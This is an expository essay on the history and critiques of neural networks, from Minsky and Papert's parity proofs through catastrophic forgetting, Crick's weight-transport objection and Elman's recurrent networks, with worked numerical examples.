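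The parity problem is to decide whether an odd number of inputs are on. With two inputs, it is the same as XOR. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n inputs only if at least one of its tests examines all n of them, so small local tests are not enough.

Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, gives a compact version of the proof. Any test is equivalent to a weighted sum of "masks", where a mask is 1 if every input in a certain set is on and 0 otherwise. XOR, for instance, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which uses two masks of size one and one of size two. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, not on which ones. Averaging a correct machine over every way of shuffling the inputs therefore gives another correct machine, in which all masks of the same size have the same weight. Call that weight b₁ for masks of size one, b₂ for size two, and so on. If t inputs are on,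 the total is

f(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂t(t − 1)/2 + …

because t inputs contain t(t − 1)/2 pairs, and similarly for larger sets. This is a polynomial whose degree is at most the size of the largest mask. As t goes from 0 to n, the total has to be below the threshold, then above it, then below it again, crossing it n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so the largest mask must have size n.

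The weights also become very large. To get a total of exactly 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, masks of size one, two, three and four need weights of 1, −2, 4 and −8. (With three inputs on, the total is 3 × 1 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 1.) Minsky and Papert proved that for any choice of weights that makes the totals for odd and even numbers differ by at least 1, the largest weight for n inputs must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹, which for 100 inputs is about 6 × 10²⁹.

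A hidden layer removes the difficulty with the weights. For four inputs, the network can use four hidden units, each connected to every input with a weight of 1. Their thresholds are set so that the first comes on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. They connect to the output with weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1. If three inputs are on, the output receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if two are on it receives 1 − 1 = 0. This is consistent with the theorem, since every hidden unit is connected to all the inputs, but n hidden units with small weights to the output are enough for n inputs. Minsky and Papert knew of machines like this, and in a 1971 progress report they guessed that such a machine could do little more than a low-order perceptron, which is wrong for parity.

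Hidden units also make it easy to combine decisions. If the inputs are divided into three equal groups, A, B and C, one weighted vote can determine whether more inputs are on in A than in C, and another can determine whether more are on in B than in C. Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron of fixed order can determine whether both are true for groups of all sizes. A network with two hidden units can, because each hidden unit computes one of the votes and the output unit comes on only if both hidden units do.

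Connectedness, meaning whether a figure is all in one piece, is harder. Suppose each test covers only a small region, and a long figure is in two pieces. A change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. If the machine's total starts 1 below the threshold, each change must raise it by more than 1. No test covers both ends, so the increases add up to more than 2, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected. A step-by-step program can solve the problem easily. Liu describes Minsky and Papert's robot, which moves around the image and never has to store more than two positions.

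### The 1988 edition

Minsky and Papert's 1988 prologue and epilogue discussed the PDP group's parity network but contained no new theorems. The network had four inputs, four hidden units and one output, and it learned to classify all 16 possible input patterns after 2,825 passes, or 45,200 trials. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had presented this as a success. In a passage that Olazaran quotes, Minsky and Papert asked, "Is this a good result or a bad result?" They thought nobody could tell without knowing why the network needed so many trials. Papert likewise asked "Smart or stupid?" about the XOR network, which took 558 passes, or 2,232 trials.

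They were worried because going from two inputs to four multiplied the number of trials by about 20. If each further pair of inputs did the same, ten inputs would take some 375 million trials and twenty inputs more than 10¹⁵. Two runs of differently built networks cannot establish such a trend, but nobody had a theory that ruled it out. A table that stored the answers for four inputs would have needed only 16 trials. Minsky and Papert had written in 1969 that the important question about a learning machine is how much faster it learns than a random or exhaustive search.

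Minsky and Papert also objected to how people described backpropagation. It is a form of hill-climbing (though it moves downhill, reducing error), so it can get stuck in local minima. They said everyone in the early years of cybernetics had known that hill-climbing solves easy problems but usually becomes impractical for large ones. They thought newcomers had mistaken an efficient way of computing a gradient for a way around this limit. They called it "technically wrong" to say, as the PDP chapter had, that the method leads to solutions in virtually every case.

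In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Navy's research office, Minsky (1988) explained why larger networks might do worse. The numbers that went into a sum can't be recovered from it, so a unit that adds up hundreds of signals gives the rest of the system nothing to take apart and reuse. Minsky also expected a single network that learned several different kinds of task to suffer from interference, which would get worse as the network grew. He compared this to a gene whose product serves both the heart and the brain. Any change that improves one will probably harm the other, so neither can improve much. If the gene is duplicated, each copy can change separately. Minsky suggested duplicating the hidden units of a network that had got stuck for the same reason.

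Minsky's remedy for a whole mind was a "society of mind," a collection of many specialized "agencies" with few connections between them, in which some agencies supervise others. The report praises neural networks for tolerating noise and damage and for finding useful generalizations, and recommends combining them with symbolic methods. It also labels the prediction about size a conjecture and says it was too early to know who was right.

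### The replies

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams said in 1986 that their networks rarely got stuck, and Minsky and Papert replied that this was true only of small problems. Sejnowski answered, in an interview with Olazaran, that a theorem is only as good as its assumptions, and that the switch from threshold units to smooth ones had changed one of those assumptions.

Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s a method was considered efficient if it needed a few thousand trials, but that by 1989 a million was "not so bad". He also said it was still unclear whether the new networks could solve any difficult problem. Tomaso Poggio, who worked on machine vision at MIT, thought the networks might well "go the way of perceptrons" once the hype was over.

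Papert's 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) retells the first controversy as the story of Snow White. He and Minsky were supposed to have killed the princess, who stands for neural networks, but the heart they brought back was a pig's. Their 1969 book had shown only the limits of networks with one layer. Olazaran observes that the criticisms of 1988 had less effect than those of 1969, because too many researchers already considered backpropagation good enough to work with.

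### Local minima and scale

Larger networks turned out to have less trouble with local minima. Dauphin and colleagues (2014) explain why in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*. At a local minimum, the error has to rise in every direction. If it were equally likely to rise or fall in each of a million independent directions, the chance that it would rise in all of them would be one in 2 to the power of a million. Real directions are not independent, but the reasoning suggests that most places where the slope is zero have a way down on some side, like mountain passes. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska and colleagues (2015) trained networks of different sizes on images of digits. The small networks' final errors varied widely, while nearly all the larger networks reached similar, low errors. Their mathematical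 explanation requires some unrealistic assumptions, but the experiment supports the same conclusion. The networks of the 1980s were small enough that bad local minima were a reasonable worry.

The strongest evidence against Minsky and Papert's prediction is that error falls regularly as networks grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained language models, large networks that learn to predict text, over a wide range of sizes. The loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, followed a power law. It was proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.076, and to the amount of computation raised to the power −0.050. Some of these trends held while the quantity being increased grew more than ten-million-fold. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) showed that the amount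 of training text should grow with the network, and added a floor below which the loss cannot fall because text is partly unpredictable.

Minsky and Papert correctly expected the method to need a great deal of computation. If loss scales with computation to the power −0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2²⁰). They also expected the method to stop working, which it has not. The large models of 2026 still learn by following a gradient, and they write software and prove theorems, so such networks can solve at least some difficult problems.

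Interference has not grown as Minsky expected either. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore studied networks that represent many more features than they have units, so that the patterns for different features overlap. Adding units gives the patterns more room, which reduces the overlap. In their small models, the error caused by overlap fell in inverse proportion to the number of units in a layer, and the open language models they examined followed roughly the same law. These results concern features learned together, and do not show that a network can learn one task after another without damaging what it learned earlier.

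The idea of specialized parts has done better. Many large language models now contain groups of units called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each piece. But the experts all learn by the same method and nobody assigns their specialties, whereas Minsky had imagined agencies that used different kinds of representation.

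Parity itself is still difficult. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. The gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct, so it gives hardly any information about which one to learn. With about 30 inputs, their networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training. Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that the problem becomes easy if training also supplies the intermediate results, so that the model can work out the parity of two bits at a time. This supports Minsky and Papert's view that some problems need to be solved in steps, but they wrongly took parity as typical of the problems people care about. Text and images contain many partial regularities, and learning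 any one of them already reduces a network's errors. In a parity problem, a network that has found all but one of the relevant inputs still does no better than chance.

### The butler's pantry and the letter Q

McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, commented on Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), which set out the subsymbolic view of networks. McCarthy set aside how a network learns and asked what it could know once it had learned. His objection would therefore stand even if learning were instant and required no resources.

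McCarthy's example was a PDP network that recognized kinds of room from their contents. Its inputs were facts about a single room, such as whether it contained a stove. They could not express that a butler's pantry is between the kitchen and the dining room, or that a small windowless room is a closet if it adjoins only a bedroom. Adding a unit for each pair of rooms would take 45 units for a house with ten rooms, and what the network learned about rooms 1 and 2 would not carry over to rooms 7 and 8. McCarthy thought the designers might have to start again from scratch. He said the network lacked elaboration tolerance, the ability of a representation to take in additional phenomena without being rebuilt.

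NETtalk could not be told a new pronunciation rule and could have learned one only by changing its weights over many examples. Someone who reads English aloud can learn from one sentence that Q stands for a "ch" sound and X for "sh" in Chinese names, and pronounce the names correctly from then on. McCarthy thought the reader clearly does not do this by instantly adjusting thousands of synapses.

Smolensky's tensor products could represent a relation such as "between" by giving it a role for each of the three rooms, but they did not explain how a network could act on a sentence about the letter Q. In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)* (1988), McCarthy complained that Smolensky's published answer had not dealt with words with special pronunciations. McCarthy found Pinker and Prince's example of "high-sticked" even more telling. This hockey term takes the regular ending because,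 like "flied out", it comes from a noun.

More computing power would not have solved this. A NETtalk with a trillion weights would still have processed only seven letters at a time, with no way to enter a fact about Chinese spelling. Most current language models use a different design, the transformer, introduced in 2017. It takes a long text as input and calculates, for each new text, how strongly every word should affect the others. The input can therefore include any relation that people can put into words, even one between rooms that were not in the model's training data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use them in sentences. It usually did so correctly, without any change to its weights.

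McCarthy was right that learning a fact from one sentence does not require adjusting thousands of connections, but wrong to suspect that this counted against networks. A language model holds the new fact in the activity of its units while it processes the text. Unlike a person, who still knows the fact about the letter Q the next day, the model then needs the sentence in its input again. Training the fact into the weights would avoid this, but it can damage what the network learned earlier.

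## Sudden forgetting and the comparison with the brain

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a network that had learned to add one to a number forgot how almost as soon as it began learning to add two, which does not happen to people. In the same year Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected that networks trained by backpropagation do not learn the way brains do.

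### Ones and twos

McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 through 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. Then they trained it only on 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 through 2 + 9 and 1 + 2 through 9 + 2). *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives the network's accuracy on the ones facts during this second stage.

| Training on the twos | Ones facts correct |
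| --- | --- |
| None yet | 100% |
| Within the first 5 trials | 20% |
| After 5 more | 1% |
| By 15 trials | 0% |

The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets, so by these figures the network was getting sums wrong even while it was still being trained on them.

A second experiment copied one that Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had done with people in 1959. Their subjects learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it when they stopped improving on the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right, even though some of its input units indicated which list to recall. According to Wikipedia's *Catastrophic interference*, changing the number of hidden units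 or the learning rate did not eliminate the forgetting, but training on both lists together avoided it.

The strict scoring counted an answer as forgotten unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its correct value. Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found that a network with a score of zero could often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of the learning must have survived, though later work found cases where none had.

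Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached the same result with networks that learn to reproduce their input as output. Such a network can model recognition, because an input it reproduces well is probably one it was trained on. When Ratcliff trained the networks on items in sequence, they rapidly forgot even well-learned ones. They also had trouble distinguishing studied items from new ones, and further learning could make this worse. French describes an extreme case in which a network has learned to reproduce so many patterns that it can reproduce anything, and so treats every input as familiar.

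Connectionists already knew that overlapping patterns interfere with each other, but McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the problem had received little attention because people described it as mild or easy to avoid.

### Why shared weights cause the loss

A network with two weights can show the cause. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and after each trial each weight changes by half the error times its own input. The old fact is that the input (1, 1) should give 1. Both weights start at zero, and the network learns this fact in one trial, which raises each weight to 0.5. The new fact is that (1, 0) should give −1.

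| Trials on the new fact | w₁ | w₂ | Output for the new fact (should be −1) | Output for the old fact (should be 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.5 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.5 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Many | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

After two trials the old answer has the wrong sign. The network can store both facts, since w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 would get both right. But the new fact's second input is zero, so only errors on the old fact can change w₂, and the old fact is no longer part of the training. If training alternates between the two facts, the weights move toward the values that fit both, reaching about −0.92 and 1.92 after ten rounds.

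Learning the new fact damages the old one because both use w₁. If the old fact had been coded as (0, 1), learning the new one would not have affected it.

### Separate codes and rehearsal

In 1991, Robert French proposed reducing the overlap between the patterns that code different items. His method adds a training step that slightly raises the activity of the hidden units that respond most to an item and lowers the activity of the rest. Each item is then coded by a few units, and items share fewer of them. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns. But overlap also lets a network apply what it learns about chimpanzees to gorillas, and French reported that networks with such sparse codes generalize less well.

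Another remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing old items in with the new ones. It works, but the old items have to be available. In 1995 Anthony Robins described a method that does not need them. Before the new training starts, it feeds the network random inputs and records the outputs. These made-up pairs roughly reflect what the network has learned, and mixing them with the new material protects much of it, though less well than the real items would.

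Ken McRae and Hetherington questioned whether the comparison with people was fair. Barnes and Underwood's subjects were adults who had been learning all their lives, while McCloskey and Cohen's network knew only the first list. McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample of items from a highly regular domain. When it then learned further items from the same domain one set after another, the catastrophic interference disappeared, because the new items resembled what the network already knew and required little change. This is a good reply for domains like English spelling, but it helps less with arbitrary pairs like "dax" and "regal", which people also remember.

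### A fast store that trains a slow one

The most ambitious reply starts with evidence from brain damage. In the 1950s, surgeons operated on a patient known as HM, removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but seemed to have kept older ones.

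McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, explain how the brain avoids sudden forgetting by proposing two memory stores. The hippocampus quickly records particular events, then reinstates them repeatedly in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, in between other experiences. Each repetition changes the neocortex's connections only slightly.

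To show why the cortex should learn slowly, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly used a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they presented only the penguin, the network learned quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, but its answers about birds became much worse. When they mixed the penguin in with the other facts, learning took far longer but hardly disrupted what the network already knew.

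The evidence from animals fits the theory fairly well. Rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of an experience performed as if they had never had it, and those whose damage came later did much better. A fading memory would have been weaker after the longer delay, so something must have strengthened or moved it. Recordings also show that hippocampal cells that are active together while a rat explores tend to be active together again when it sleeps, as they would be if the hippocampus were replaying the experience.

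One experiment French describes fits the two-store theory less well. Rats learned that food came after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. The return to 40 seconds took as long as the earlier switch, as if the first lesson had been wiped out. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch quickly. French suggests that catastrophic forgetting may affect animals without two separate stores, but rats have a hippocampus, and McClelland and colleagues rely heavily on rat experiments. The theory would have to hold that this kind of timing does not use the fast store.

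The two-store theory uses McCloskey and Cohen's finding to explain how memory is organized. This is a strong defense of connectionism in general, but it implies that a single network of the 1980s kind cannot be a complete model of human memory, because people learn arbitrary facts quickly and keep them.

### Continual learning in language models

Engineers call the ability to keep learning without such losses continual learning. A survey chapter, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), says that deep networks almost completely lack it. Developers have mostly avoided the problem by training a language model on a huge mixture of text, which interleaves the subjects, and then keeping its weights fixed while people use it. Assistants that remember a user from one day to the next usually save notes as text and put them back into the model's input, which resembles having the fast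 store without the slow one.

Several studies of 2025 and 2026 tried to put new knowledge into the weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions it had been able to answer. After ordinary training of all the weights, its score on the old questions fell by 89 percent, so catastrophic interference is still quite easy to produce. Their method uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and changes only the slots that the new facts activate unusually strongly. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11 percent. The method is close to French's remedy of 1991, but because the model has so many slots and its other weights don't change, it can keep the overlap it needs for generalizing.

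How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *RL's Razor* (Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, 2025) compared models taught a new task by copying worked examples with models rewarded for good answers among those they produced themselves. At the same level of skill on the new task, the rewarded models had forgotten less. Models forgot more the further their answers to the new task moved from the ones they would originally have given, and the answers of models that learn from their own attempts tend to move less.

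*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a method that comes closer to a fast store training a slow one. A worked example in the model's input improves its answers without changing its weights. The model is then trained to match those answers without the example. A single model trained this way learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. Learning a few skills is far from learning through years of daily experience, but the result shows that learning with shared weights does not have to cause the complete loss that McCloskey and Cohen found.

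### Crick's objection

In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) wrote that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects." The most serious problem was how backpropagation sends errors backward.

Suppose a network has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit in a chain, and each unit passes on the sum of its weighted inputs. If the input is 1 and both weights are 0.5, the output is 0.25. If the target is 1, the error is 0.75. Backpropagation calculates the hidden unit's share of the error by multiplying 0.75 by w₂, the weight from the hidden unit to the output, which gives 0.375. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon, the fiber that carries its signals away. Adjusting the synapses on the neuron's near side would require information about that strength. *Random synaptic feedback weights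 support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) summarizes Crick's point that information would have to travel rapidly back along the axon from every synapse it makes. Chemicals do move backward along axons, but far too slowly for this.

A second set of neurons could carry the errors back instead. Its synapses would have to match the forward ones exactly and stay matched as they changed during learning. Many areas of the brain are connected in both directions, but neuroscientists do not think the connections match so precisely. Connectionists knew about the difficulty, and Rumelhart and David Zipser called it a major problem.

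### Learning without a matching copy

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the backward weights do not have to match the forward weights. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. It works because the forward weights adapt to the backward ones.

The chain shows how this can happen even in a bad case. Suppose the backward weight is −1 and w₂ is 0.5. The hidden unit at first gets an error signal with the wrong sign, so w₁ falls when it should rise, and the output gets worse. Once w₁ is below zero, the hidden unit's activity is negative, and the ordinary rule for w₂ lowers it until it is negative too. The backward weight then has the same sign as w₂, and the error shrinks. If the steps are small, the weights end up at about −1.58 and −0.63, and their product is almost exactly the target of 1.

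On handwritten digits, a small and easy problem, networks trained with random feedback had an average error of 2.1 percent, against 2.4 percent for backpropagation. *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* lists conditions in which random feedback does poorly, including deeper networks and limited training data. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, a paper of July 2026, notes that good learning mainly requires the backward weights to have the same signs as the forward weights. It proposes a rule that neurons could use to match the two sets of weights much more closely than by sign alone.

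A related difficulty is that a weight's correction in backpropagation depends on activity elsewhere in the network, whereas a synapse is thought to change mainly according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. Predictive coding addresses this by having each layer predict the activity of the next, with separate units measuring the error. Training fixes the output at its target and lets the hidden activity settle where the sum of squared errors is smallest.

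In the chain, the input predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, but with the output held at 1, the hidden unit settles at 0.8. This leaves an error of 0.3 at the hidden unit and 0.6 at the output, where the prediction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The hidden error is w₂ times the output error, as in backpropagation, although both errors are smaller than backpropagation's 0.375 and 0.75. Each weight can change by the product of the error at one end and the activity at the other. Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, showed that a network of this kind approximates backpropagation using only local changes. The output error still has to reach the hidden unit through a connection as strong as w₂, so Crick's problem remains. It is easier here because the forward and backward connections join the same two units and could stay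 equal by following the same local rule.

### Teaching signals in mice

Until recently, there was only indirect evidence on whether the brain has similar error signals. Experimenters usually do not know whether a given neuron should become more or less active for an animal to do better, so they cannot tell a correct error signal from an incorrect one. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by choosing how particular neurons affected the task. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward the angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. All six mice learned the task.

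The researchers compared activity near each neuron's cell body with activity in its distant dendrites, the branches where feedback from other areas arrives. When the pattern was moving toward the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were more active than expected from the activity near their cell bodies, and those of the unhelpful neurons were less active. The reverse happened when the pattern moved away. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have affected both groups alike. When the researchers switched on inhibitory cells that suppress these dendrites, the difference disappeared and the mice did not learn. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and its senior author, Mark Harnett, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that it was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

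This removes one reason for thinking the brain could not use backpropagation, namely that it could not send each neuron its own correction, but it does not show that the brain does use it. The signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, while backpropagation uses the error itself. Researchers do not know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only affect activity at the time. Suppressing the dendrites may also have disrupted more than the teaching signal. A conference abstract, *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025), suggests that dendrites in this layer of the cortex may signal only that something important is happening. An October 2026 review, *Local processors*, still calls backpropagation biologically implausible and favors the idea that each neuron computes its own error in its dendrites by comparing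 feedback with incoming signals.

Some neuroscientists think a model of the brain needs more than a realistic learning rule. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes work by a group that includes Harnett and Tomaso Poggio, who had doubted the networks of the 1980s. The group argues that a model should also be able to organize the machinery that adjusts its connections, since no engineer lays out a brain, and has built a network of randomly connected units that does so.

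### What the objection proves about psychology

Crick's objection counts fully against anyone who claims that neurons carry out backpropagation as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described it. Most connectionist psychologists claimed less. McClelland and colleagues call their simulations an abstract illustration and "not detailed neural models." In a theory at this level, knowledge consists of connection strengths, similar things have similar patterns, and learning proceeds by small corrections. Backpropagation is then a convenient way to find the weights, and another method that found similar ones would work equally well. Feedback alignment does seem to find similar ones, since the hidden units in the digit experiment learned to detect much the same features. Crick's objection doesn't affect the past-tense model, because that model had no hidden layer and sent no errors backward.

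Some psychological claims are still vulnerable, though. When the evidence for a model is the order in which it makes mistakes, or the number of trials it needs, a different learning rule might change the result. The PDP group had also cited the slowness of neurons to argue that its models were closer to the brain than rule-based programs, so it could not dismiss Crick's facts about axons as irrelevant. Defenders of the classical view had little to gain from this, since nobody had found out how neurons store a rule either.

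The forgetting problem was more damaging to connectionism as psychology because it concerned what people remember. A realistic substitute for backpropagation would not have solved it. McClelland and colleagues argue that the interference affects any system that learns by adjusting connections from experience, and the two-weight network above, which has no hidden units, loses its old fact without backpropagation.

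## Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

Most networks of the 1980s kept nothing from one input to the next, which is a serious handicap in processing sentences. In "The boys who chase the dog see the girl", the main verb is "see" rather than "sees" because it agrees with the plural noun "boys", five words earlier.

NETtalk handled order with a seven-letter window. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave several reasons why a fixed window is unsuitable for language. The window has to be as long as the longest sentence, and the same pattern becomes a different input when its position changes. The inputs 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 are one pattern shifted by two steps, but they share only one active unit, so what a network learns about the first helps little with the second.

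Jeffrey Elman, who worked at San Diego alongside the PDP group, built a network that reads one word at a time. After each word it copies the values of its hidden units onto a set of "context" units, and the next word arrives together with that copy. If x is the input, h the hidden values and y the output, then at step t

h_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1})

y_t = σ(V h_t)

where W, U and V are tables of weights. Since h_{t−1} was itself computed from h_{t−2}, a trace of every earlier word can survive. The task is to predict the next word, so the text supplies its own targets. Backpropagation adjusts the weights, but it treats the copied values as ordinary inputs, so the error goes no further back than the current word.

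### What the network learned about words

Elman tried simple sequences first. In one, the consonants b, d and g came in random order, each followed by its own vowels to make "ba", "dii" or "guuu". After 200 passes the network predicted the vowels well, including how many would follow each consonant. It also predicted when a consonant was due, but not which one.

The best-known experiment used 29 words in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move", run together without a break. Each word had its own input unit, so the input didn't show any similarity between "cat" and "mouse". The network had 150 hidden units and went through the sequence six times. Since nobody could predict the next word with certainty, Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word actually followed in that context. The cosine between the two lists of numbers averaged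 0.916, where 1 means that their proportions match perfectly.

Elman then averaged the hidden patterns for each word and grouped the words by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs. Within the nouns, living things separated from objects, people from animals, and breakable things from food. The verbs split according to whether they needed a direct object. The network learned these distinctions from word order alone. McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

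A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that the averaging might produce such groups without any learning, because words of the same class follow similar words. Elman therefore grouped all the individual patterns, more than 27,000 of them, and found that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. Another test is more open to Plate's objection. Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and without further training its averaged pattern took the place that "man" had held. But the weights from the unit for "zog" were still at their random starting values, so its place in the grouping depended almost entirely on the words before it. The network had good expectations about what belongs after those words but had not learned the new word.

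Elman's network could also learn some grammars exactly. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained one on strings from a finite-state grammar, meaning one whose strings can be checked by a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The network learned to recognize the grammar's strings perfectly. But since Chomsky's work of the 1950s, most linguists had held that a finite-state grammar cannot describe English, because English clauses can sit inside other clauses.

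### Starting small

George Miller and Chomsky argued in 1963 that nobody could learn from statistics a language in which distant words must agree. In their example, 17 words separate "people" from its verb, "are". A learner who only counted which words occur together would need to hear every sequence of words that could fill the gap, which would take far longer than a lifetime. Elman (1993) replied in *Learning and development in neural networks* that a network fits a function to the data instead of storing a table of counts, and that such a function can extend to sequences that were not in the data.

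The test was an artificial language with subject-verb agreement, several types of verb, and nested clauses, as in "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". The network failed when it was trained on the whole language from the start. It sometimes matched the main verb to its subject across several clauses but then got a neighboring subject and verb wrong, as in "girl chase".

Elman found two ways to train the network successfully. One was to train it in five stages, beginning with 10,000 simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points each time, until all were complex. The other used the full language throughout but limited the network's memory. Elman wiped the context units after every third or fourth word, then after every fourth or fifth, and so on until the network kept its whole memory. The first stage took 12 passes through the training data instead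 of five, but the final result was as good.

Elman proposed that a short memory filters the input. Only simple sentences and fragments fit inside it, and from these the network can learn nouns, verbs and number without the confusion of long-distance agreement. Those early categories then narrow the search for the rest of the grammar. Children also have short memories, and perhaps they learn language well *because* of this. If so, they need less inborn grammar than Chomsky supposed.

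Douglas Rohde and David Plaut of Carnegie Mellon tried and failed to reproduce the benefit of starting small in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997). They used nearly the same grammar and network, and in most versions added restrictions of meaning, so that only people could walk something, for instance, and only a dog could be walked. They ran 240 trials, half with staged input and half with 75 percent complex sentences from the beginning. Staging never helped, and it was especially harmful in the version without these restrictions, the one most like Elman's. They then looked for a case that favored starting small and found one, but its language was unlike English, because every sentence was complex and the inner and outer clauses were unrelated, without even agreement in number.

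Rohde and Plaut also tried settings close to Elman's, including starting weights between −0.001 and 0.001, where theirs had ranged from −1 to 1.

| Settings | Order of training | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to Elman's | Simple sentences first | 0.107 |
| Close to Elman's | Full language throughout | 0.088 |
| Rohde and Plaut's own | Full language throughout | 0.0042 |

The settings mattered far more than the order. Several settings changed at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but the tiny starting weights are a likely one. With weights that small, every hidden unit begins near 0.5 whatever the input, so the context units carry almost no information about earlier input. Rohde and Plaut (1999) reported in a longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, that limiting memory was also unnecessary, and that both restrictions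 did more harm as the language became more like English.

This removes Elman's evidence that a short memory helps children, but it strengthens the answer to Miller and Chomsky, since the network learned the nested clauses without any special teaching. Its predictions were nearly perfect with one relative clause, good with two, and much worse with three or four, which people also find hard.

### Why the error signal fades

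Elman's network never sent an error back more than one step, so it could learn to retain a word for a later prediction only if doing so also helped with the predictions in between. The obvious improvement is backpropagation through time, which treats a network's run over a sequence as one deep network with a layer for each step, all sharing the same weights, and passes the error back through every layer.

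Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, showed why this tends to fail in his 1991 diploma thesis. In the simplest case, a single unit feeds back to itself with weight w. Each step back multiplies the error signal by w and by the slope of the unit's activation function, which for a sigmoid is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, ten steps reduce the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size. In a layer of many units, each factor is a matrix instead of a number, and *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* (1995) traces the difficulty to the product of these matrices.

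A larger weight looks like the cure, but Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved that it is not. They considered what a unit must do to remember one bit. Their example used tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of up to 1. If the feedback weight is above 1, such a unit has two resting values, one positive and one negative, and stays near whichever it is in despite small amounts of noise. At those values, however, the curve has flattened out. The factors are easy to calculate:

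| Feedback weight | Resting values | Factor per step | Signal left after 17 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.62 | 0.0003 |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 0.39 | 0.0000001 |
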